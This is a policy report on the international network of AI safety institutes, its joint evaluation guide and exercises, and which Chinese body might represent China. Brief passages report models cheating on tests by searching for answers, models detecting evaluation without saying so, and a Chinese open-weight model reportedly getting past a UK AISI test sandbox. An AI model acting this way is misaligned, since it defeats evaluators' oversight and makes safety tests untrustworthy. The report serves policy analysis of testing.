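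To keep testers from tailoring a prompt too closely to one test, the guide recommends splitting the questions into separate sets: two to five for first experiments, 70–80% for improving the prompt, and 20–30% for the reported score. The members call the percentages a rule of thumb and say that the number of questions usually matters more. On a benchmark of 100 questions, for example, the final test would have only 20 to 30 questions, and a score near 50% would have a standard error of 9 to 11 points.

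Other advice matches problems from the exercises. Testers should check a judge model against human graders, keep complete logs, read transcripts of failed runs, and try a few questions before paying for a full test. They should look for models that cheat, for example by searching for the answers online, and for signs that a model has detected that it is being tested. A model may detect a test without mentioning it, and the members say researchers do not yet know how to measure that.

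The guide omits much of what governments most want to know about dangerous models. It does not cover agents, though the members say much of its advice also applies to them. It also leaves out attacks on safeguards, a model's tendency to behave in certain ways, and studies of how much a model helps a person carry out a task. The guide gives testers little help in judging whether a model would make a real cyberattack or biological weapon more likely.

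Several institutes have published their own answers to the open questions, but these do not bind the other members. According to the UK AI Security Institute, the French institute recommends first asking which decision a test could change, then running small tests to see whether larger ones are worthwhile. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) argues for testing complete products because those are what people use. The Canadian institute favours openness, except about details that would help criminals or let developers train their models on the test. How much of a test set to keep secret is still in dispute.

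### What passes between members

The exercise reports and joint publications show that the members exchange a good deal of material, most of which anyone can now read or download. There is less public information about any sharing of secret test sets and unreleased models, which would reveal the most if exchanged.

| Material | On the public record | Not public |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | The consensus, the guide, exercise reports, and instructions for translating and grading | Informal advice between institutes |
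| Code and logs | Code and output logs exchanged in the pilot; British, Singaporean and American testing software | Whether members regularly see each other's internal code and logs |
| Results | Scores and sample answers from three exercises | Which model earned which score in the two later exercises; what members tell each other about domestic tests |
| Test sets | Translated prompts in an online repository; ten fraud tasks written by Kenya | Any exchange of secret questions about weapons or cyberattacks |
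| Model access | Joint tests, mostly of open-weight models | Whether any member has given another access to an unreleased model |

The joint exercises used open-weight models, with one clear exception, the closed model in the fraud tests. Seah and colleagues do not name that model or explain how the testers got access to it, so its use does not show that a developer gave the network special treatment.

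Some pairs of members have cooperated more closely. Hersey (2024) reported in *First steps for world's AI safety bodies overshadowed by US, UK uncertainty* that, by late November 2024, the American and British institutes had jointly tested an Anthropic model, separately from the network's pilot. The two have since written a joint paper on analysing test logs, which the network's guide recommends.

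The Canadian institute suggests that testers could securely send details of successful jailbreaks to the network's members as well as the model's developer. There is no public evidence of a regular channel for sharing such details. The members have not disclosed how often they exchange results from their domestic tests or whether all ten receive the same information.

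## Who would represent China

The network's members are institutes and government offices, so China would need a body of this kind to represent it. The members have published no entry requirements, but how much a partner can contribute depends on four things. It needs a government mandate, because otherwise its promises bind only its own staff. It also needs the technical skill to run evaluations and find faults in those run by others, and access to developers' models, especially before release. Finally, it needs the freedom to report bad results, because the other members would learn little from a partner that reported only good ones.

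Few current members would pass all four tests. The American institute no longer publishes its assessments, and most members had no early access to Anthropic's Mythos model. It is fairer to compare a Chinese candidate with these members than with an ideal institute.

Access to released models also matters less in China, because Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their best models, which foreign testers can examine without a Chinese partner. One such model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, got past a UK AISI testing sandbox (a sealed-off test environment) in August 2026, according to researchers cited in The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. A Chinese partner would add most by getting access to models before release.

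### How CnAISDA came about

CnAISDA, China's official counterpart to the safety institutes, appeared more than a year after the British and American ones. In July 2024, Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the technology company Baidu, publicly called for a Chinese institute that could take part in the growing network, as Elmgren and Guest recount in *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?* That month, the Communist Party's leaders included a system for supervising AI safety among their goals for the next five years.

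Several groups then competed for the role. Beijing and Shanghai each set up a local institute. The Beijing institute, led by Yi Zeng, shortened its English name to "Beijing-AISI". Zeng had also announced the Chinese AI Safety Network, in which Araujo and colleagues found little sign of government involvement. Elmgren and Guest thought pride was a further obstacle, because China would be copying a British and American invention and would look foolish if it founded an institute to join the network and the members then turned it away.

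CnAISDA made its debut in February 2025, at a side event of the AI Action Summit in Paris. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, presented it as China's equivalent of the other institutes and wrote that it had been "established with government support". DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) lists eight member institutions:

- Tsinghua University
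- the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID)
- the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory
- the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT)
- Peking University
- the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation
- the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI)
- the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute

Neither of the two local institutes is on the list, although Zeng works at the Institute of Automation. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) interviewed dozens of people for the most detailed study of the association, *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*. They argue that a coalition spared the government from picking a winner. Canada, France and India had built their institutes in a similar way, so this structure is not unique to China.

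The most puzzling member is CCID, which belongs to the industry ministry and has little connection with AI. Singer and colleagues suggest it may provide administrative support, or speak for industrial development among people mostly concerned with safety. It also does some work for the military industry, which could make some foreign governments wary of the whole association.

At the launch, CnAISDA proposed a global system in which the United Nations would be "the central platform for governance consultations" and the world's safety institutes would share best practice alongside it. It also wanted early-warning thresholds for AI systems that could cause a catastrophe, and international exchange of research and technical tools. Much of this is close to what the network already does.

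### An organisation or a list of members?

Shortly after the launch, the newsletter Geopolitechs dismissed the idea that China now had a safety institute. Its writer, who had attended the summit, called CnAISDA "a loose network without a secretariat or executive body" and thought it was unlikely to test models soon.

Singer and colleagues found much the same four months later. CnAISDA appeared to have no staff, research teams or budget of its own. Its address and telephone number were at Tsinghua University, and its website was only in English. Singer and colleagues still thought it useful, because it gave foreign institutes a single point of contact and the people behind it had good connections in government. Xue Lan of Tsinghua, for example, advises the State Council, China's cabinet.

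The disagreement is therefore mostly about how useful a body without staff can be. It may be quite useful for exchanging views on test design. For a joint testing exercise, the member institutions would have to do the work, and the other governments would need to know which institutions had agreed to do it.

CnAISDA's government backing is better established than its staffing. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, a later article by the same three researchers, reports that an official of the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, has publicly confirmed that the government backs CnAISDA. However, there is no public sign that CnAISDA can commit a ministry to anything or require a company to submit a model.

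Since its launch, it has mainly held meetings and issued declarations. In July 2025, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, it held panels with foreign experts and reissued a set of safety commitments that 17 Chinese companies had signed the previous December. The new version put slightly more emphasis on international cooperation and severe risks. DeepSeek, the best-known Chinese developer, signed the first version but not the second.

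A year later, on 18 July 2026, CnAISDA organised a closed-door evening on evaluation and standards, a subject closer to the network's own. According to the Institute for AI International Governance's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026), more than 70 people came, including members of delegations from Britain, the United States, Singapore and South Korea. Yao presented Tsinghua's work on safety benchmarks and automated testing, and participants discussed whether countries could recognise each other's standards and what role safety institutes should have. The account repeats the claim that CnAISDA represents China, but doesn't mention CnAISDA having its own staff or carrying out any evaluations.

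### CAICT and its tests

CAICT is a think tank inside the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. It has a leading role in the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, the trade group that collected the 17 companies' commitments. Of all the candidates, it most clearly has both an official position and regular contact with developers. *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts* (Elmgren and Guest, 2024) recommended it as the partner for work on evaluations.

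CAICT launched a safety benchmark in April 2024 and has updated it regularly. In July 2025 it released results for 15 models: nine of Alibaba's Qwen models, four of Zhipu's GLM models and two from DeepSeek. CAICT used several tests to assess how safely each model handles computer programming, and assigned it one of four risk levels. *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026), an issue of the political scientist Jeff Ding's newsletter ChinAI, relays these results from a CAICT report of November 2025.

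| Risk level | Models |
|---|---|
| Controllable | 1 |
| Low | 3 |
| Medium | 9 |
| High | 2 |

Eleven of the 15 models thus fell into the upper two levels. CAICT is linked to the government, so its willingness to publish this about its own country's leading developers counts in its favour. But CAICT defined the levels itself and they cover coding, so a "high" rating does not mean that a model could help someone build a weapon. The ratings are also not comparable with British or American results, which use different tasks and scales.

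CAICT reports most of its results without naming the model. For example, it reported that a Chinese reasoning model released in 2025 produced harmful content three times as often when testers tried to provoke it. A developer or customer can do little with that finding without knowing which model it was. The network's members also did not name the models they tested in their two later exercises.

CAICT named DeepSeek's R1 in a test it ran with the financial technology company Ant Group. The testers found that 6% of the model's reasoning touched on sensitive categories, which they called a new kind of "content security risk". Chinese regulators use "content security" to mean keeping politically unwelcome material out of a model's answers as well as preventing ordinary harm, so a Chinese safety score needs to be read carefully. CAICT's wider testing platform, Fangsheng, covers gender bias, violent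 content and "public order and morality". One of its benchmarks checks whether a model appeals for rights of its own, which is closer to the worry about losing control of AI.

For 2026, CAICT invited companies to register their models for tests in June and July, after which it would issue certificates and publicise the results. The programme covers five areas:

- the safety of models themselves, including those that write code
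- the platforms on which companies develop models
- applications, such as AI smartphones
- the use of AI agents to automate security work
- infrastructure, with a test of how independently AI can write code

Registration is voluntary, so a company with a weak model can choose not to register. The certificates are another difference from UK AISI, which does not certify models.

### Shanghai AI Laboratory, BAAI and Concordia AI

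The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, runs the Chinese tests most like those of the British and American institutes. In July 2025 it published a framework for managing severe AI risks together with Concordia AI, a research group with offices in Beijing and Singapore. The two then used the framework to assess a range of Chinese and foreign models. Their tests covered risks that Chinese evaluators had mostly neglected, such as strategic deception and help with chemical or biological weapons. The laboratory ran them with Inspect, the testing software that UK AISI developed. According to AI Frontiers, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, remarked on how closely the risks and methods matched Western ones.

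A Chinese team that already uses Inspect would be less likely to have the problems that software differences caused in the network's pilot exercise.

The laboratory's main purpose is to support the Chinese AI industry and produce technical breakthroughs, so it would be judging both its competitors and the companies it is supposed to help. It also has no known right to see other developers' unreleased models.

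BAAI has a similar conflict, since it also develops advanced AI. Its strength is bringing people together, through an annual conference that has included AI safety sessions with foreign speakers and through close involvement in unofficial dialogues between Chinese and Western scientists. Singapore has worked with it on red-teaming, which means attacking a model to find its weaknesses. But in March 2025 the US government put BAAI on its Entity List, which bars organisations under American jurisdiction from trading with it or transferring technology to it. The list does not forbid non-commercial contact, though it is unclear how much technical work on AI this allows, either with BAAI or with CnAISDA, of which BAAI is a member.

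Concordia AI is easier for foreigners to approach. One of its staff helped write the International AI Safety Report. Concordia AI could contribute expertise to a working group, perhaps as an observer under the scheme IAPS proposed. It could not speak for the Chinese government, and nothing suggests that the government has asked it to.

It is unclear how freely these bodies could report bad news. All CnAISDA's members are subject to state supervision, according to DigiChina, and the heads of Chinese universities are generally party officials. Yet researchers at Peking University named DeepSeek's R1 when they publicly described a flaw in it, even though the company was then a source of national pride. A short question about the distance between two paths in a tree could make the model reason endlessly. So criticism of a leading developer is possible, at least on a technical matter. It would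 be harder to report that a Chinese model gave real help with a biological weapon, and there is no public example of such a report.

### The regulators

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet censor, has far more power over developers than any of the research bodies. It wrote the rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, and it runs a register of algorithms that works almost like a licensing system. Under rules from 2023, companies that offer generative AI must carry out security assessments, which focus mainly on preventing politically sensitive output. Elmgren and Guest considered the administration influential but poorly suited to international work, and it seems very unlikely to share an embarrassing result with a foreign institute.

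Its priorities also differ from the network's. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) found that Chinese authorities still concentrated on information security and content, and that the leading laboratories generally treated safety as compliance. Several people told its researchers that American limits on chip exports left the laboratories with fewer resources for testing. The legal scholar Zhang Linghan said in an interview summarised by ChinAI that Chinese rules do not require regular red-teaming of the most advanced models, and instead depend mainly on researchers' ethics and prompt reporting to the government.

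The administration does much of its technical work through TC260, a committee of the national standards body. TC260 wrote the standard for testing generative AI outputs, with checks for bias, privacy violations and forbidden political content. An early draft also mentioned long-term risks such as deception by AI and the production of biological weapons, but the first draft of the more authoritative national standard left them out. Much of the network's work is on common testing practices, so TC260 could be a useful contact even if another body held China's seat.

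### What Framework 3.0 adds

TC260 also publishes China's main official statement on AI risks, the AI Safety Governance Framework. The first version, published in 2024, was voluntary. The second appeared in September 2025. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) saw growing concern in the second version about the abuse of open-source models and the loss of control over AI. According to China Daily, Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai AI Laboratory called the change a "major leap" because the core aim was now to keep the technology under human control.

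TC260 released version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework on 14 September 2026, during the national cybersecurity week. In the official notice, Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the committee presents it as an update with the same structure: a classification of risks, technical responses to them, and broader governance measures. On loss of control, the notice gives only the general principle that AI should remain "safe and controllable". It doesn't mention a duty to test models or a body that would test them.

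The new material concerns AI agents. Zerkalo.az's *Китай разворачивает новую систему кибербезопасности на базе ИИ* lists agents with excessive permissions, malicious instructions, hacked agents and leaked passwords among the risks covered. These are practical ways to lose control of a system, and the network's third exercise tested some of the same problems. Two weeks earlier, Wang Lihong, a senior official of the Cyberspace Administration, had warned of a more serious risk, advanced models that escape their test environments and attack real systems.

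Binding rules on agents may have more effect on testing than the framework does. In May 2026, the Cyberspace Administration and two other agencies issued a policy that names "operational loss of control" as a risk and requires developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from an agent's improper behaviour. China has also begun drafting a compulsory national safety standard for agents, which Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, told Reuters would be the first in the world. If the standard requires outside tests, the body that runs them could become a more natural partner for the network than CnAISDA.

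### Newer testing bodies

No single national institute has emerged so far, but several organisations are building up testing. In May 2026, the national computer emergency response team announced an initiative to test the cybersecurity of AI, under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration and other agencies (Digital Policy Alert, *National Computer Network Emergency Response Technical Team announced initiative on AI cybersecurity*, 2026). Zerkalo.az describes national trials in which 251 teams from 151 organisations used AI to find vulnerabilities, detect attacks and spot suspicious agents. Those trials measured how well AI defends computers rather than how dangerous a new model is.

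Beijing also has a new testing centre, which the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Data & AI Security Testing Center Inaugurated* (2026) announced in March. The industry alliance made a "national testing and validation platform" one of its goals for 2026, according to SESEC's *China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance 16th Plenary Meeting in 2026* (2026). But the platform's stated purpose is to spur innovation, and nothing suggests that it would examine unreleased models for severe risks.

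The table applies the four tests to the main candidates.

| Body | Government mandate | Technical skill | Access to models | Freedom to report bad results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CnAISDA | Official backing, undefined powers | Only through its members | None of its own known | No evaluations to judge by |
| CAICT | Part of the industry ministry | Regular tests, strongest on coding and content | Companies register by choice | Publishes high-risk ratings, mostly without names |
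| Shanghai AI Laboratory | State-backed, but no known testing mandate | Strongest on severe risks | No known right to unreleased models | Has published risk tests of Chinese models |
| BAAI | State-backed, but no known testing mandate | Good, with some red-teaming | Its own models | Little evidence |
| Concordia AI | None | Good, in partnership | No known right to unreleased models | Outside government, but works partly in Beijing |
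| Cyberspace Administration and TC260 | Strongest | Mainly through technical committees | Legal powers over companies | Weak, since the administration is also the censor |

No candidate meets every criterion. The most workable arrangement would probably be for CnAISDA to hold whatever seat China had, and for CAICT or the Shanghai laboratory to do the testing. The other members would then need a separate promise from the Chinese government about what the testers could share.

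### Does China want to join?

China has not publicly asked to join the network, and has said it wants the United Nations to play the main role in governing AI. ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026) reports that foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun stated this position in September 2026. He also called for "true multilateralism" and said that no single country or company could find effective solutions alone.

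Chinese institutions also object to exclusive groups. In April 2026, 16 scientific societies declared their opposition to "exclusive 'small circles'" in AI, according to Xinhua's *Chinese scientific groups launch initiative on open, fair global AI governance*. They were probably reacting to a leading AI conference that had cited an American sanctions list to bar certain Chinese scholars from submitting papers. But Chinese delegates in Paris had made the same complaint about the network itself. Geopolitechs reports that they believed the Biden administration had used the safety institutes to standardise testing within the West and shut China out.

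China has been more flexible in practice than in its official statements. It attended the Bletchley Park and Seoul summits, neither of which was a UN meeting. According to DigiChina, Chinese experts joined some of the network's first sessions in San Francisco, although China had no formal part in them. The founders of CnAISDA described it from the start as a partner for foreign safety institutes, which suggests that China is open to working with them. Singer and colleagues think the government backed CnAISDA mainly to take part in global discussions, and less out of fear of catastrophe.

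China may also have objected to being left out because it wanted to join. The evidence from 2024 and 2025 is consistent with the Chinese government being willing to consider an invitation but not wanting to risk a refusal. It is harder to say whether this is still true, because China has since founded its own organisation.

### WAICO

Premier Li Qiang proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai, where it will have its headquarters. The founders include Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries, according to TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Eight more countries, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, signed at the end of the month, according to Fudan University's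 *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

Accounts differ on whether WAICO fits China's preference for the UN. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) describes it as an attempt to shape the rules outside the UN system. But UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing and called the organisation a "natural development" of China's earlier proposals.

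WAICO is a very different kind of body from the network. It has a treaty and member states, and its declared purposes include narrowing the gap in AI between rich and poor countries. At the conference that followed the signing, President Xi Jinping promised 5,000 training places for people from developing countries. Governance and standards make up only one part of its planned work, as a contributor to CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* points out, and no joint testing of models has been announced. (Whether China's exclusion from the network strengthens such rival bodies is a separate argument.)

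Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* predicted that WAICO, then still planned, would replace CnAISDA as China's main vehicle for AI safety governance. That had not visibly happened by July 2026, when CnAISDA held its evening on evaluation two days after the signing. The two could divide the work, with WAICO dealing with governments and CnAISDA with other institutes.

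Kenya, a founding member of the network, may also belong to the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). *China Plants The Flag* (2026), from the newsletter AI Central, lists it among the ten African signatories, with South Africa and Ethiopia. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) and The Astana Times' *Why Kazakhstan's WAICO Membership Matters for Its AI Ambitions* (2026) do not name Kenya, but both give only examples of the founders. More surprisingly, *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), from Kenya's national broadcaster KBC, does not mention a Kenyan signature either. But its wording closely follows Xinhua's, so the omission may mean little. Kenya's signature is plausible but rests on one newsletter. If Kenya did sign, it broke no published rule of the network, whose members have never promised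 to stay out of other organisations.

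## How Britain and the United States differ over China

Britain coordinates the network and the United States founded it, so China is unlikely to get in unless both agree. British governments have generally been readier than American ones to include China in talks on AI, but there is only weak public evidence that Britain would give China a seat and that the United States is blocking it. Neither government is known to have said on record whether China should be a member, and there are no known press reports of the two arguing about it, even from unnamed officials.

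The evidence about American views is indirect. In November 2024, IAPS wrote that members of the network, particularly the United States, had raised concerns about how China might misuse AI. It named no official and did not claim that these concerns had decided the guest list. It also reported that Gina Raimondo, then the US commerce secretary, had hinted she might invite Chinese scientists to the San Francisco meeting. American officials may therefore have objected to the Chinese government joining, but not to every Chinese participant. The closest thing to a public position is NIST's remark in February 2026 that American participation helps to "counter authoritarian influence", but this concerns the purpose of the work, not who may join.

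In early 2025, DigiChina listed the explanations observers were privately discussing for China's absence. China might have been slow to set up an institute, the organisers might have wanted only "like-minded" partners, or Chinese officials might have feared the embarrassment of founding an institute and not being invited. DigiChina concluded that "the back story remains unclear". Even if the organisers did want only like-minded partners, that would not show whether Britain and the United States disagreed.

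### Sunak invites China to Bletchley Park

Rishi Sunak's government made its most important decision on China before the network existed, when it invited Chinese officials to the 2023 summit. According to Singer (2024) in *How the UK Should Engage China at AI's Frontier*, Britain accepted that China's interests in AI differed greatly from those of democracies, but thought the risk of catastrophic harm made it necessary to include China. Singer calls the invitation politically difficult but correct, and thinks Britain was well placed to act as a bridge between Washington and Beijing.

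Sunak's predecessor, Liz Truss, objected to the invitation. In a letter quoted by the South China Morning Post, she told him that "no reasonable person expects China to abide by" what such a summit agreed. The article concedes that she may have been right but still supports the invitation. Her objection mattered little for the Bletchley Declaration, which contained no binding rules. It would matter more if China had to promise to keep other institutes' test results secret.

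Chinese officials came on both days, but the hosts left them out of a meeting on safety and security risks, according to the South China Morning Post. The British government's list for the second day's session on testing does not include China, which fits the newspaper's account.

The Biden administration signed the same declaration as China, so it evidently accepted China's presence at a general discussion. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) called the summit "a major diplomatic achievement" because Britain had persuaded both powers to sign, along with Brazil, India and Indonesia. James Cleverly, Britain's foreign secretary, took Chinese participation for granted and argued for including still more countries. "If it was just Euro-Atlantic and China, we would miss stuff," he told reporters, according to Quartz.

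Britain turned to the United States for technical cooperation. The University of Southampton's *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023) notes that the two countries signed agreements on shared AI safety standards, under which NIST would work with the British taskforce that became UK AISI.

### The Biden administration and the founding members

The United States hosted the network's first meeting and announced its members, so the Biden administration most likely made any decision to leave China out. Chinese delegates in Paris later blamed it for China's exclusion. But Britain had co-hosted the Seoul leaders' session that produced the founding document, also without China, and there is no public sign that it objected to the narrower group in Seoul or in San Francisco.

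Some Chinese experts attended sessions in San Francisco, as Raimondo had hinted. The simplest reading is that the United States wanted only governments it trusted as members, and that Britain went along with this. But that reading is inferred from guest lists, and China's lack of a national institute in 2024 would explain its absence almost as well.

### Britain under Starmer

Keir Starmer's Labour government began with an audit of Britain's relations with China. When Foreign Secretary David Lammy visited Beijing and Shanghai in October 2024, Singer urged him to raise AI safety as one of the few subjects where British and Chinese security interests overlapped. Singer also advised Britain to check that any technical exchange did not improve Chinese AI.

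At the Paris summit in February 2025, Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign a declaration on the ethical development of AI. A London analysis from September 2026, which the Armenian site mitk.am published in translation, cites this as an example of how Britain tends to follow the United States in deciding which agreements not to join.

By 2026 the British government was looking for AI partners mainly among countries of similar rank. ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026), a Reuters report from April, quotes Technology Secretary Liz Kendall on plans to work with "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada in a field dominated by the United States and China. Kendall said many countries wanted to learn from UK AISI after its tests of Anthropic's Mythos model. She added that the plans should not weaken Britain's "deep, close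 and enduring relationship" with the United States. She did not rule out working with China, but a plan to increase middle powers' influence relative to the United States and China gave Britain little reason to seek China's admission to the network.

### Trump and Burnham at the United Nations

Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026. On one day that September, he and Donald Trump set out opposing views on global rules for AI. Hughes reports in *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments* that Trump told the UN General Assembly his country "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control the technology. Trump had already called fears about AI safety a hoax. Hours after the speech, Burnham called for "a single set of global principles and standards" and offered Britain as an "honest broker".

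Trump did not mention the network, and his words do not necessarily apply to it, since it cannot bind any government. His officials' motives are less well documented. The Straits Times' *Trump brushes off AI doomsaying to guard US lead over China* reports that the officials were wary of undercutting the American lead over China. It also reports that some wanted stronger safety measures, while others feared that regulation would stifle innovation. The article relies partly on unnamed people who knew about the internal discussions.

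The same administration negotiates with China directly. Before Trump met Xi Jinping in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides would discuss how to share methods for testing advanced AI, according to a Reuters report cited by VOA. American policy therefore does not rule out all work with China on testing.

Burnham's case for British leadership relied on good relations with every side. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he named the EU, the United States and China when he told reporters that Britain was "uniquely positioned" for the role. At the UN he called Britain "America's closest ally" and then said "We work with China", which he mentioned alongside India and Brazil. He planned to seek an agreement through the G20, the group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027. China already belongs to the G20, so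 Burnham can negotiate with it there without deciding whether to invite it to a new forum.

Britain was more cautious about an existing text, a call that week by more than 20 governments for measures to control the most advanced models. Norway and Finland led the call. Neither China nor the United States endorsed it, according to The Journal's *Burnham wants UK to lead on developing AI safety*, and Britain did not sign it either. The Chatham House comment *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) describes Britain as "noticeably absent" from a group arguably made up of middle powers.

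Burnham said that his G20 plan would bring together initiatives such as Norway's. In the analysis on mitk.am, a person familiar with the government's thinking said another reason for not signing was that formal agreements at this stage might alienate the White House. Darren Jones, a former cabinet minister, told the Press Association that Britain had "special access to American AI models" through UK AISI, which was partly why the government would want to stay in step with the United States. He thought Britain should have signed anyway.

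The same analysis suggests that Britain might turn to China if the United States refuses to negotiate. Isabella Wilkinson of Chatham House pointed out that Britain and China had held close exchanges on technology and cybersecurity in the past. Gina Neff of Cambridge University thought Britain might bring the Americans in by building ties with China. These are outsiders' views, and no minister is known to have proposed turning to China.

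### The September request to withhold models

On 24 September, two days after Burnham and Trump met in New York, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give UK AISI their new models until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers* identifies Politico's sources only as a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official.

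The official said the aim was to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners. Asked why, the official answered, "Because they're American companies", and said this was the policy for every new frontier model. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. The White House did not respond to Politico or Bloomberg, Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, and OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg. There is good evidence that the request was made, though it comes from anonymous sources.

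According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Anthropic had already released Claude Mythos 5.1 to selected partners on 1 September without giving it to UK AISI, the first time it had left the institute out of its pre-release tests. Henry de Zoete, UK AISI's director, then wrote to Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee. He said Anthropic had told the institute that no organisation outside the United States had the model, and that UK AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

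The White House's role in the decision on Mythos 5.1 is less certain. In its announcement, Anthropic said only that it was "coordinating with the U.S. government" to widen access. Politico inferred that the company appeared to be following the request. British officials had earlier told the Financial Times that the decision was part of a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies. If so, more of the responsibility would lie with Anthropic.

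The official's claim that this was standing policy is also hard to check. UK AISI's early test of GPT-6 Astra fits the claim only if American testers had seen the model first, and it is unclear from the reports whether they had. But the administration had been tightening its control for months. Earlier in the year, it had blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national, as Bloomberg reported (via Business Standard). In July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) described the government as dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

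The reports describe a request and do not mention a legal order. Even so, the companies had to choose between cutting off one of the best-funded government testers in the world and risking angering the White House, according to the Greek news site enikos.gr's account of Politico's report. The site adds that the American institute was short of capacity, with a few dozen technical staff and a growing number of models to assess. A rule that American testers go first could therefore mean long delays for everyone else.

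The timing was bad for Burnham, who had just told the UN that UK AISI worked closely with the United States and the leading laboratories. His government played down the matter. A spokesperson said the institute "continues to work closely with the US government" and with both companies. According to Hughes, British officials had also told AI firms that they expected full visibility of new models, and had threatened to legislate for it. Such a law could pressure the companies, but it could not make the US government lift its restrictions.

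Even if the administration reversed its position in October, as the Telegraph reported, the episode showed that UK AISI needs the companies' goodwill and, in practice, American permission. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who has represented Britain in UN work on AI, said in the analysis on mitk.am that the institute is Britain's strength and that weakening it would weaken the country's attempt to lead on safety.

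None of the reports connects the request with British policy on China, so any link is an inference. But Britain probably could not offer a Chinese institute early access to American models, because it does not control that access. Pressing for a Chinese seat against American wishes would probably also be risky, because the White House has shown that it can interrupt the tests on which UK AISI's reputation depends.

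### Burnham's compact

On 30 November, Burnham told a committee of MPs that he wanted the G20 to agree a compact on AI at its Manchester summit on 27 and 28 November 2027. He cited a letter from UK AISI, which said that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though the institute remained "highly uncertain" about this. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* sets out his four principles:

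- People should keep control of AI systems and be able to step in when something goes wrong.
- Developers should be open about risks and report incidents.
- Independent experts should assess how well companies manage those risks.
- The public should benefit from AI, for example through science and medicine.

The principle of independent assessment is the most relevant to the network. If China accepted it, someone would have to assess Chinese developers, and other governments would want to know whether they could trust the results. Burnham offered UK AISI's expertise for assessing companies' models, but he is not known to have proposed a role for the network or Chinese membership in it.

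The compact has little chance of covering the leading developers without American and Chinese consent. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain can use its presidency to lead on global guardrails but needs the support of both countries. Politico reached the same conclusion in December, according to enikos.gr. One of Politico's unnamed sources favoured something close to a "coalition of the willing", and another thought success would be a huge victory for middle powers. A coalition could start without the two largest AI powers, but it would leave out the countries where companies build most of the best models.

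Some people in the British government have a two-stage plan, according to Politico's unnamed sources. Britain would start with technical standards that AI companies could largely supervise themselves, many of which are already under discussion or in development. The second stage, a formal global agreement on regulation, would be much harder, and the United States, China or both would probably resist it. The plan is not on record, as the four principles are.

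The timetable is also awkward. Burnham takes over the G20 presidency from Trump at the Miami summit in December 2026, but the summit has no separate session on AI, and British officials expect to promote the principles in private. UK AISI is due to publish proposed technical standards for discussion before then. Detailed negotiations would follow in 2027, though Burnham told MPs that waiting until November 2027 to agree safeguards would be too late. Tim Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer who chairs a parliamentary group on AI, said the four principles needed a lot of work. A Labour MP told Politico anonymously that neither Beijing nor Washington had any idea what Britain wanted from the G20.

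Britain has not settled its own rules either. In *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, Breese (2026) describes a government that wants to lead the world on regulation but struggles to agree how far the rules should go. Breese reports that AI Minister Kanishka Narayan said at the Labour conference that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". This makes it harder for other countries to know what they would be signing up to.

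### The San Francisco Declaration

In November 2026, shortly before Burnham presented his principles, Britain signed the San Francisco Declaration, a US-led agreement to protect the supply chains behind AI. China is not a signatory. According to VOA, the other signatories are the United States, Japan, South Korea, Australia, India, Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. Six of the ten signatories also belong to the network.

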